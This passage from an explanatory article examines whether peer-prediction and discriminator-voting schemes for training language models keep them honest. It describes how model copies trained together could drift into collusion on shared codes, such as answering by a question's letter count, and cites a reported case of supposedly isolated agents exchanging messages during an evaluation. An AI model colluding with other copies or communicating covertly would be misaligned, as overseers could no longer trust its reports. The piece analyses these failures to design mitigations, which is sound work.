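
However, she would get the same score by reversing her own reports. Because the score doesn't distinguish truth from its exact opposite, Chen and colleagues start the discriminators close to a truthful strategy and limit how far training can move them from it. This may help keep honest models honest, but a developer who doesn't know whether a model is honest can't assume that it starts close to a truthful strategy.

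Signals that take little effort to observe also remain a problem. If all the inspectors report whether each product is dented, the determinant is 0.25 and the reward is about 0.06, about 60 times what honest inspectors earn. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because the inspectors are coordinating on something other than the products' quality.

The generator's reward depends on whether its answer fits the discriminators' majority vote, so a mistake most of them share can still mislead it. Chen and colleagues report that their method improved factual accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods, and that models with 7 billion parameters matched or beat some models with 65 billion. These results don't establish how well the method works when a discriminator deliberately deceives.

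### When all participants learn from the same score

In an equilibrium, no participant gains by changing its strategy *alone*. But if the participants are copies of one model and training updates them together, training will tend to favour whatever strategy scores best when every copy adopts it.

The factory inspectors earn an average of 0.0135 by reporting honestly. Depending on what the expert has learned, they can instead earn 0.69 by all reporting dents, or 0.392 by always saying "bad". Copies could learn either habit by trial and error in ordinary training, even if no copy plans to collude or messages another. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* shows that learners converge on honesty, but its result doesn't rule this out because it concerns participants that each learn from their own rewards.

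Participants can nearly always find some signal that takes little effort to observe. Gao and colleagues note that people who see the same description of an item can turn it into a shared code. Models could do this with the text of a question, for example by answering "yes" whenever it contains an even number of letters. A designer could disrupt such codes by wording the question differently for each participant, but they could still base their answers on its topic.

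Participants may also communicate deliberately. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages during an evaluation. Designers therefore need to test whether participants are isolated.

One way to restore the conditions of the proof is to train one model at a time and score it against peers that don't change during its training. Inventing a new code is then useless because the peers won't adopt it. This works best if the peers are honest and come from other developers. If each newly trained model becomes a peer in the next round, the group can still drift towards a shared habit, but more slowly.

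The designer can also watch for sudden rises in scores. If the inspectors' average score rose from 0.0135 to 0.69, the owner should suspect that they had found something easier to report than product quality. Gao and colleagues suggest basing the probability of a check on the participants' reports, so that unusually close agreement could trigger more checks. Honest participants also agree closely on easy questions, so the owner would have to open some boxes to find out why the inspectors agreed.
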